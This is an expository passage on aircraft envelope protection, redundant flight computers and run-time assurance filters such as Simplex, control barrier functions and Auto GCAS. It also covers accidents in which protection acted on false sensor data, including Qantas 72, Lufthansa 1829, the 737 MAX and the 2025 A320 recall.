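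Airbus replied that an A320 wouldn't have entered the dive, because its computers would have kept it level. The main argument for hard limits, though, is that they let pilots react faster. A pilot who sees another aircraft ahead can pull the stick straight to its stop, confident that the aircraft will neither stall nor break. Without that protection, the pilot has to find the limit by feel, and few airline pilots have experienced 2.5 g, so few would recognise it. Hard limits can also prevent accidents that pilots cause by overcontrolling. In November 2001 the tail fin of an American Airlines A300, an older Airbus without this kind of protection, broke off after the pilot's excessive rudder movements, and the aircraft crashed.

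Single accidents can't show whether hard or soft limits save more lives, and the available statistics don't either. Airbus (2023) reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. That is a manufacturer's figure, and newer aircraft also differ from older ones in their displays, engines and crew training. Even if protection accounted for the whole reduction, it wouldn't show that hard limits are better than soft ones, because Airbus includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the types with envelope protection.

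Whether a pilot should be able to override a limit probably depends on the limit. Beyond the stall angle the wing produces less lift, so a pilot gains nothing by exceeding it, and a hard limit does little harm as long as the angle is measured correctly. The load factor limit leaves a structural reserve that a pilot might reasonably use to avoid a mountain. An override is most useful when the sensors are wrong, as on Qantas 72 in 2008 and Lufthansa 1829 in 2014, when protections acting on false data pushed the nose down.

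### Computers that check each other

A faulty flight computer could move the elevator to its stop without a command from the pilot. Certification rules therefore require that no single failure be catastrophic, and that any catastrophic combination of failures have a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

Airbus builds each flight control computer with two channels. The command channel calculates the orders for the control surfaces, and the monitor channel checks them with its own processor, memory, power supply and software. If the two results differ by more than a set threshold for longer than a set time, relays disconnect the computer from the actuators. The computer can't determine which channel is wrong from only two results, so both channels shut down and a standby computer takes over almost instantly.

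Briere and colleagues explain that the threshold and the delay are compromises. If they are too small, healthy computers drop out, because sensors are slightly inaccurate and the two channels aren't perfectly synchronized. If they are too large, a wrong order can reach the elevator. The engineers therefore work out the largest error that could escape detection and assess how it would affect the aircraft's handling and structure.

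On the A340-600, a long-range airliner, four such computers can control pitch. A primary computer, PRIM1, normally does so. If it fails, PRIM2 takes over, and if that fails too, the secondary computers do. One computer is enough to fly the aircraft, and Traverse and colleagues say three would meet the safety targets. The fourth lets an airline dispatch the aircraft with one out of order.

A single design error could still make four identical computers fail together. On the A320, two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) therefore share the work with three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Different companies built the two types around different processors. Within each type, the command and monitor channels also run different software, so there are four programs in all.

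Two events in service show why using two types of computer is justified. On an A320, an air-conditioning failure let the electronics overheat, and both ELACs shut down because one batch contained a component that couldn't tolerate the full temperature range in its specification. On an A340, an unusual fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In both cases the other type of computer kept working. Airbus's own engineers reported these two events, which occurred over more than 40 million flight hours. That is still a lot of common-cause failures when the target is one catastrophe in a billion hours.

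This independence is becoming harder to keep. Traverse and colleagues report that, as suppliers of electronic parts became fewer, two teams choosing parts separately were increasingly likely to pick the same ones. To keep the computers independent, Airbus now has the teams agree to choose different parts.

The backup computers are simpler than the primary ones, which makes them more robust, but they have fewer functions and provide less envelope protection. If an aircraft falls back on them, the pilot may still have control, but without the usual limits on commands.

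### Losing the protection

The computers also need trustworthy measurements. Airbus airliners carry three air data and inertial reference units, which supply airspeed, attitude and other measurements. Normal law requires at least two independent sources that agree. When the computers can't get that agreement, or when enough other equipment fails, they switch to a simpler law. Mixed cases vary with the aircraft and the fault, but the general pattern is this:

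| Law | What the computers do with the stick | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Treat it as a request for a result | All limits apply |
| Alternate | Usually still treat forward and backward movement as a load-factor request | Some limits disappear, and warnings may replace stall protection |
| Direct | Move the control surfaces in proportion to the stick | No envelope limits |

Normal law survives any single system failure, according to Airbus, but some combinations of failures remove it. The Airbus design then gives the pilot more authority instead of failing closed. This is sound, because a limit based on a false reading can force the aircraft into the ground. But the crew can lose the protection just when they have lost reliable instruments and have the most to work out.

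Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost its stall protection on 1 June 2009. In a storm over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to alternate law without that protection. The pilots put the aircraft into a climb, it stalled, and they never recovered. All 228 people on board died.

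Before the tubes froze, the computers would have prevented a sustained pull on the stick from stalling the aircraft, but minutes later the same pull could stall it. Airbus's guidance shows why crews need to know which control law is active. Airbus tells crews who suddenly need maximum performance to rely on the protection and pull the stick fully back if necessary. If a stall warning sounds, however, they must immediately begin stall recovery, because the aircraft may have switched to an unprotected law. Traverse and colleagues say the system clearly warns the crew of the control law's status. On flight 447, the pilots had to take in that information while other alarms were sounding and just after the autopilot had disconnected.

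In 2012 the BEA, France's accident investigator, found that the crew had pushed the aircraft into a stall after mishandling the problem with the iced-up sensors. A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused the crash. Bir (2026) notes in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* that the companies remained civilly liable after the acquittal.

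On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision, convicting both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fining each the maximum of €225,000. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible", and that the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026) reports that the prosecution's case concerned poor training and a failure to follow up on earlier incidents. The case did not concern the decision to let protection lapse when data disagree. Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court.

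## Run-time assurance: safety filters and backup controllers

*Run-time assurance* lets engineers use a controller that nobody has proved safe. They place a verified filter between the controller and the machine, and the filter replaces any command that would lead to danger. Envelope protection on airliners works similarly on a pilot's commands. In run-time assurance, the commands may also come from a neural network or from code that a stranger has uploaded.

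Engineers verify the filter because verifying the controller is often impractical. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, note that a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. Any change to the software would invalidate the result. Mathematical proof is laborious too. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, ran to about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years. A filter can be far simpler than the controller it guards, and engineers don't have to prove it again when the controller changes.

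### The constraint set and the safe set

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call the controller's command the *desired input*, u_des, and the command that reaches the machine the *actual input*, u_act. The filter calculates u_act from u_des and the machine's current state, such as its position and speed. It must keep the machine safe and, within that limit, keep u_act as close to u_des as possible.

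The *constraint set* contains every state within the machine's limits. The safe set is the subset of those states from which the right commands can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, so it is in the constraint set, but it can't stop in time, so it is outside the safe set. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. It is therefore safe only if its distance d from the wall satisfies

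d ≥ v²/(2a)

At 100 miles an hour, or 44.7 m/s, with braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 44.7²/16, or about 125 metres.

A filter that checks ten times a second needs a little more room, because the car travels about 4.5 metres between checks. If the controller also accelerates at 3 m/s² in that interval, the car reaches 45 m/s and then needs 126.6 metres to stop. The filter must reject the acceleration if the car is less than about 131 metres from the wall. With one check a second, that distance would be about 188 metres.

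The safe set also depends on the backup controller. If the backup brakes at 4 m/s², the car needs 250 metres to stop instead of 125. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest safe set that any permitted commands could achieve the *viability kernel*. Designers often use a smaller set because the kernel's exact boundary is hard to calculate for a complicated machine.

Some filters simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state instead of calculating the boundary. They check that the machine stays within the constraints until it reaches a condition it can safely remain in, such as a car being parked or an aircraft flying in circles. Hobbs and colleagues call this an *implicit* approach, as opposed to an *explicit* formula such as v²/(2a). It works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead the filter simulates.

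### Switching to a backup: the Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* was about 20 years old when Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, described it, and engineers still use it widely. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. Engineers have verified a simpler backup controller and a monitor that chooses between the two. In each cycle:

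1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in one cycle later if it carried out the command.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it isn't, the monitor discards the command and uses the backup's command instead.

Suppose the car is 28 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the advanced controller keeps commanding an acceleration of 3 m/s². After a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the car would be 25.99 metres away at 20.3 m/s and would need 25.76 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command. A second cycle of acceleration would leave the car 23.9 metres away and needing 26.5 metres to stop, so the monitor switches to the backup, which brakes at 8 m/s². The car stops about 23 centimetres from the wall.

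If the machine is in the safe set now, it will still be there after the next cycle, because the monitor has checked the advanced controller's command and engineers have proved that the backup's command keeps it there. The same argument applies to every later cycle. This proof of safety doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so the controller may be faulty or even malicious, provided it can't bypass or alter the monitor.

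The designer must also decide when to return control to the advanced controller. If the monitor does this as soon as the danger has passed, the machine may switch rapidly between the two controllers. A *latched* monitor avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed delay or a person's approval.

### Correcting a command: control barrier filters

In the Simplex example, the car goes from accelerating to full braking within a tenth of a second. Passengers dislike repeated switches like this, which can also wear out a machine's actuators. An *active set invariance filter* intervenes more gradually. It usually relies on a *control barrier function*, whose value h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge.

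For the car, h can be the spare distance, meaning the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2a)

If u is the car's acceleration, with negative values for braking, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/a). The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

−v(1 + u/a) ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The car may use up its spare distance, but the less it has left, the more slowly it may do so. When h reaches zero, it may use no more. Solving for u gives the highest acceleration the filter allows:

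u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

In each cycle, the filter finds the u that minimises (u − u_des)² while obeying this limit and the limits of the engine and brakes. For the car, this is u_des or the barrier limit, whichever is smaller. For a machine with several inputs, the filter has to solve a *quadratic program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

The table compares the two kinds of filter for a car travelling at 20 m/s with a controller command of +3 m/s². The braking rate is 8 m/s² and α is 0.5 per second.

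| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | Barrier limit on u | Barrier filter's command | Simplex command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 m | 100 m | +12 m/s² | +3 m/s² | +3 m/s² |
| 75 m | 50 m | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² | +3 m/s² |
| 65 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 | +3 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² | +3 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

Engineers call barrier filters "minimally invasive" only in the sense that the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition at that instant. At 20 m/s, the filter starts to reduce the requested acceleration about 80 metres from the wall, while Simplex doesn't intervene until about 28 metres. A larger α makes the barrier filter intervene later and more sharply. Hobbs and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they simulated both methods on an object approaching an obstacle, with the barrier filters intervening more smoothly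 but slightly more conservatively.

Barrier filters are also harder to design. The input must directly affect how fast h changes, so distance to the wall won't work as h, because it shrinks at the car's current speed, which the brakes can't change instantly. Spare distance works because it takes speed into account. If something unexpected has pushed the machine outside the safe set, the optimisation may also have no solution, and Hobbs and colleagues say a backup controller should be present for that case.

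The Robotarium is a robotics laboratory where users upload their own code over the internet to control a group of small robots. The staff can't verify every program, and the users want their experiments to run as written, so a barrier filter prevents collisions while changing the robots' movements as little as possible.

### Checking the backup as it runs: Black-Box Simplex

Simplex needs a backup that engineers have already proved safe, which is difficult for machines with complicated dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. Their backup controller may be wrong, because a decision module checks each of its plans before using it:

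1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller produces a plan that starts with this command and then tries to bring the machine to a condition in which it can stay safe forever.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

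For the car, a plan might be to accelerate for a tenth of a second and then brake to a stop. If the next plan fails the check, the car continues with the previous plan and starts braking. It needs the stored plan because a moving machine can't refuse a new plan and do nothing.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. Because a module could meet that standard by rejecting every new plan, they also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control, provided that its commands always leave a way to stay safe, that the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and that the module accepts every safe plan.

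They tested the design in two sets of simulations. In the first, robots started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The researchers weakened the controllers by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the backup eventually produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. In a harder test with 12 robots, the module rejected the proposed commands ten times, yet every robot reached its target. The closest pair stayed 1.724 units apart, just above the minimum of 1.7.

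The second set used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter. The advanced controller sent every aircraft straight across a circle, so they would have collided in the middle. The backup controller used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which its designers had analysed mainly with two aircraft at a time. Mehmood and colleagues compared using these networks alone with using Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

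| Aircraft | Closest distance, neural networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

Both methods were safe with four aircraft, but the networks pushed them much further off course than necessary. With 15 aircraft, Black-Box Simplex produced a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

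The margin of half a foot was possible because the F-16 study checked plans against the same model it used to simulate the aircraft. A real aircraft would differ from its model and need a larger margin. A check that allows for uncertainty was tested on the seven robots, whose equations are much simpler than the F-16's, and took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

Computing time could be a bigger obstacle for the aircraft. The laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight in each two-second control cycle, and a plan that lasts until all the aircraft are flying away from one another may be much longer. A late check wouldn't make the aircraft unsafe, but they would keep following their old plans instead of the advanced controller. Faster computers or parallel processing would help.

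### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) brought run-time assurance into everyday military flying. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014 to prevent pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which usually happens because they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

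Auto GCAS is a Simplex system with the pilot as the advanced controller. Its backup is a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and then pulling up at 5 g. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began the manoeuvre immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path would touch the buffer, the computer carries out the manoeuvre. It hands control back to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground. A pilot can therefore dive steeply at the ground without triggering the system, as long as there is room to recover.

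On 5 May 2016 (*Fruits of Labor*, Air & Space Forces Magazine), a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder himself.

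The developers worried at least as much about unwanted activations as about missed ones. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Ranking collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots do so, which would leave them with no protection.

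In a 1995 study to find out when an activation would feel unnecessary, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still missed the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS activates with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation does not count as a nuisance.

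Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when equipment it depends on has failed. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, and they can interrupt a recovery, so the system doesn't constrain a pilot who is determined to override it. It protects pilots from mistakes, as Boeing's soft limits do, but unlike those limits it also works when the pilot is unconscious.

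Before the system entered service, the developers flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. This is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works, but it can't establish a failure rate as low as the one per billion flight hours that airliner designers aim for. Even if each recovery were an independent trial, 1,670 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560 recoveries, at 95% confidence.

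The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) gives the latest dated official count, from April 2022, in which the Air Force Safety Center credited the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (AGCAS) with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot wouldn't have recovered alone, which is easiest to accept when the pilot was unconscious. The count doesn't include crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this type, but the laboratory helped develop it.

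Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would also begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler aircraft.

### ASTM F3269 and several filters at once

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Its first edition was based on Simplex. Developers concentrate their verification on the monitor, the switching logic and the backup, so that they can use an advanced controller that couldn't pass conventional certification. The second edition also allows other kinds of filter. Hobbs and colleagues consider this approach a realistic way to certify autonomous aircraft in the near term, but they don't think a filter justifies accepting a controller that no one has any confidence in.

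The standard allows for several backups, such as one that avoids the ground, one that avoids other aircraft and one that avoids no-fly zones. Each may be correct on its own and still conflict with another. For example, an aircraft may have to climb to avoid a hill when another aircraft is just above it. A single system that handles every danger can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate filters are easier to verify and upgrade, but the switching logic must prioritise the dangers, and may steer the aircraft into a no-fly zone to avoid the ground.

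Backups can also depend on one another. Phan and colleagues studied a small rover that must never run out of power. When its battery runs low but it can still reach the last charging station, the mission planner switches to a backup that sends it there. The timing of this switch assumes that the return trip uses no more energy than the trip out. Only the navigation system's backup guarantees this, because the navigation system's advanced controller may take a longer route. The navigation system must therefore switch to its backup whenever the planner does.

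### Learned controllers

Run-time assurance suits controllers that learn, because the proof doesn't depend on how the controller reaches its decisions. In *reinforcement learning*, a controller improves by trial and error, which is dangerous on a real robot or aircraft. A filter, which researchers in this field often call a *shield*, can block dangerous actions during and after training. Hobbs and colleagues say that researchers are still working out how best to include it in training. A controller trained behind a shield may learn to rely on it and then perform badly without it.

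*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad collections of data. A monitor would watch the learned controller, and a verified controller would take over if the learned one behaved unsafely. The foundation models would help interpret the surroundings and plan, but wouldn't control the machine directly. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't show that the full design works.

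### Where the guarantee stops

The proof that a filter keeps a machine safe applies to a mathematical model of the machine. Suppose the car's filter is designed for braking of 8 m/s² on a dry road, but the road is wet and the tyres manage only 4 m/s². At 44.7 m/s, the filter will start braking 125 metres from the wall, and the car will hit it at about 31.6 m/s, or 71 miles an hour.

Designers can allow for such errors by calculating the safe set for the worst conditions they expect. If the filter always assumes 4 m/s², it will keep the car safe on a wet road, but on a dry one it will intervene 125 metres earlier than necessary. It still offers no guarantee on ice, where braking may be weaker than the assumed worst case.

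The filter also depends on data about the machine's state, and faulty sensor data can cause it to make wrong decisions. For self-driving cars, Jackson and colleagues argue that working out what is on the road is harder and more error-prone than controlling the car. In an ordinary Simplex design, the monitor and the advanced controller both get this information from complex, unverified software, so the proof of the monitor depends on that software being correct.

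Jackson and colleagues say that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and catch real dangers in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't do all of this, even with its own simpler software. Suppose it uses a laser scanner in falling snow. If it brakes whenever 10% of the readings show something close, snowflakes may stop the car on an empty road. If it waits for 90%, it may miss a motorcycle. Software that can distinguish snow from motorcycles may be too complex to verify.

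Jackson and colleagues propose that the main controller provide evidence with each command. To continue driving, it would select laser readings that show a clear path ahead. The scanner signs each reading cryptographically, so the controller can't invent readings. The monitor only checks that the signatures are valid and that the readings cover the path densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. It doesn't have to identify snow, because the controller has already left out the readings caused by snow. The sensors still have to work. They formally verified a version for laser data, but not their version for following road lanes with a camera.

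Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, the filter enforces only the constraints its designers wrote down. A filter that keeps a car away from walls will allow it to hit a pedestrian if the constraints don't cover pedestrians. Avoiding one danger can also create another, so Auto GCAS has a rule against activating during refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could endanger both aircraft.

A filter also can't help if the machine has no safe way out. The proof assumes that the machine starts inside the safe set, but a pedestrian may step out closer than the car's stopping distance, or an engine may fail and remove the thrust the backup needs. The backup may also end in an unsafe state, such as when a car avoids a wall but stops on a railway crossing. Designers must therefore verify that the machine can safely stay where the backup leaves it, taking its surroundings into account.

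## Wrong data and shared faults in the enforcement layer

An enforcement layer can work exactly as specified and still cause harm if it acts on false data and replaces a safe command with a dangerous one. A common-cause failure can also disable both the layer and the component it is meant to check.

### Qantas 72: one faulty unit out of three

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the computers did it again, less violently. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

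The aircraft had been nowhere near a stall. *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces both movements to one of the three units that supply air data. This unit was sending brief false readings, or spikes, for the angle of attack, and the computers responded as they would to a real stall.

The usual defence against one bad reading in three is to use the median. The true angle was about 2.3° and the spike was 50.6°, so the median would have been about 2.3°. Airbus didn't use the median for this measurement because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong by a similar amount, and the median would then ignore sensor 1, on the left, even if it was closest to the truth. The computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2 instead,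 with these safeguards:

1. They compared all three readings with the median 25 times a second. If one differed by more than a threshold for over a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. They limited how quickly the average could change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 jumped away from the median, they ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took the average of the current readings once, without limiting the change or comparing the readings with sensor 3. They then returned to normal operation.

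Flight 72 exposed a gap in step 4. A first spike from sensor 1 started the 1.2-second hold but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. A second spike was present when the hold ended, and the computers averaged its value, 50.6°, with 2.3° and got about 26°.

Two functions then acted on the false angle. Stall protection moved the elevator by 4°, and a second function, which counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed, added 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The computers also had a plausibility check, which switched off stall protection if the angle they were using exceeded 30°. A larger spike, of 58° or more, would have triggered that check and removed the 4° movement.

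After the first pitch-down, the monitor channel in the first computer detected a mismatch, but only because it and the command channel had sampled the angle at slightly different moments. The spare computers that took over ran the same algorithm on the same false data, and one of them commanded the second pitch-down.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Certification rules allow up to 10⁻⁷ per hour for events classed as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic". The ATSB's summary, *In-flight upset* (2011), accepts that the flaw was within the permitted range. But one event supports only a rough estimate, and the true rate could be as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence. A fleet average also hides differences between units. The air data units had produced this kind of fault three times in 128 million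 hours, twice in the same unit on the same aircraft.

Airbus's engineers had reviewed, tested and simulated the design in 1991 and 1992 without finding the gap, because they hadn't fully considered a unit that produces frequent spikes. According to the ATSB (2011), the later version has no 1.2-second hold, and it checks each sensor for erratic readings over time and rejects the unit if it finds them.

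### Lufthansa 1829: two wrong sensors against one

A majority vote gives the wrong answer if two sensors fail in the same way. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321, was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position. Their readings matched, so the computers rejected the third sensor, which was working. The aircraft pitched down near 31,000 feet and lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent, but nobody was hurt.

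The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explained the mechanism in an emergency directive that December. The angle at which stall protection starts, AlphaProt, decreases as the aircraft's Mach number rises. If the sensors freeze at 4.5° while the threshold is 8°, nothing happens at first. But as the aircraft climbs and its Mach number rises, the threshold falls, and when it passes 4.5° the computers start to lower the nose.

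In normal operation, the computers would soon stop pushing the nose down, because lowering it reduces the angle of attack. Frozen sensors keep reporting 4.5°, so the computers keep pushing the nose down. If the aircraft speeds up in the descent, the threshold falls further. EASA warned that in the worst case, even holding the stick fully back would not stop the nose from dropping.

The crew had to hold the stick back to stay level. After consulting the airline's engineers, they switched off one of the air data units, which left the computers without two usable sources. The aircraft switched to alternate law, which lacks the protection, and flew on to Munich. EASA's directive gave crews a similar procedure, so the remedy for an enforcement layer acting on wrong data was to turn it off. This works only if the requester can turn the layer off, and many security systems deliberately provide no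 way to do that.

Airbus considered two sensors failing together when it developed the A330 and A340. The ATSB says the company knew the computers would then reject the correct reading, but judged the combination "extremely improbable". That judgment is reasonable if the two failures are unrelated, but ice can block two similar sensors on the same climb. Ice also blocked the airspeed probes of Air France 447.

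### The 737 MAX: one sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX carried two angle-of-attack sensors, but an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) used only one of them on each flight. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at high angles of attack. When the measured angle was too high, the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

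On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators found that someone had miscalibrated the left sensor during a repair, so it read 21° too high. MCAS moved the tail by up to 2.5° at a time. The pilots could reverse this with switches on the control column, but MCAS acted again a few seconds after they stopped. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who did so less effectively. On 10 March 2019, a false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and another 157 people died.

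Two sensors are enough to detect a disagreement, but not to show which one is wrong. That would have been enough for MCAS. The aircraft can fly without it, so the computer could have switched it off whenever the sensors disagreed. The redesign that the FAA approved in 2020 does this. It also lets MCAS act only once for each high reading, and limits its effect so that the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

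Boeing's original safety case relied on the pilots as a second check. They could cut the electric power to the tail's motor, as the crew of the same Lion Air aircraft had done on its previous flight. But the faulty sensor also produced false warnings about stall, airspeed and altitude. In 2019, the NTSB pointed out that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS without simulating those warnings. A single fault therefore caused the dangerous command and made the pilots less able to correct it.

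### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 bound from Cancún to Newark, pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. These figures come from the NTSB's account, republished by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of accident records. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigator BEA, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control passed between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

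On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Its notice to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified the vulnerable combination as ELAC B hardware running software version L104. Airlines had to replace or modify the computers before the next flight, generally by going back to version L103+. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 of the around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the change takes three hours of labour per aircraft and that about 550 US-registered aircraft might need it.

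A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a chip, turning a 0 into a 1, without damaging the chip. SCSC (2026), the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, reports that the most common software protections detect and correct such errors. That would explain how a software version could make the same hardware more or less vulnerable. The ATSB also considered a particle strike as the trigger for the Qantas 72 fault, but didn't have enough evidence to decide.

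The investigation into the JetBlue event remains open, and it is still uncertain whether radiation caused it. The NTSB's account mentions a concern about the computer's software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced its emergency directive in July 2026, calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor". Neither document mentions radiation. The recall didn't depend on the answer, because Airbus had found a weakness that could, in the worst case, move the elevator far enough to overstress the aircraft.

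Thousands of A320s flew with the same weakness, which matters as much as the incident itself. Their good record with the previous software version did not show that the new one was safe. The two ELACs on an aircraft also normally run the same software, so only the A320's other type of flight computer is a real backup if that software has a fault.

### How much a second channel adds

Engineers often estimate the effect of shared faults with the *beta-factor model*, which Karl Fleming introduced for nuclear plants in 1975. Suppose that two channels can each shut down a machine, and that each fails at a rate λ. A fraction β of those failures comes from causes that disable both channels. The failures stay hidden until the next test, which takes place every T years. (Protection systems are often like this, because they do nothing until someone needs them.)

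At time t after a test, the probability that both channels have failed independently is about ((1−β)λt)². The probability that a shared cause has disabled both is about βλt. Averaging each over the period from 0 to T gives the probability that the protection is unavailable at a random moment:

P ≈ (1−β)²(λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With λ = 0.01 a year, T = 1 year and β = 0.1, the independent part is 0.81 × 0.0001/3, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The shared part is 0.1 × 0.01/2, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. Shared causes account for only a tenth of each channel's failures but about 95% of the pair's failures.

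| Arrangement | Independent failures | Shared failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | | | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Two channels, β = 0 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two channels, β = 0.1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three channels, β = 0.1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
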